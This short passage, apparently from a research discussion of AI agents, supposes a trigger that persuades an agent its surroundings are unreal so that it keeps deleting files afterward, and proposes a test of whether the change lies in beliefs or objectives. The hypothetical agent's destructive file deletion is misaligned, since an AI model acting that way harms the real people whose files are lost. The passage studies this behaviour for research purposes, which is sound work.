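Suspicion could also be what persists. Suppose the trigger convinces an agent that nothing in its surroundings is real, and the agent keeps deleting files after the trigger is gone because it thinks no one will be harmed. That would be a persistent state, but the change would be in the agent's beliefs and not necessarily in its objective. The experimenter could check by giving the agent good evidence that the files belong to a real person and then offering it the same choice again.
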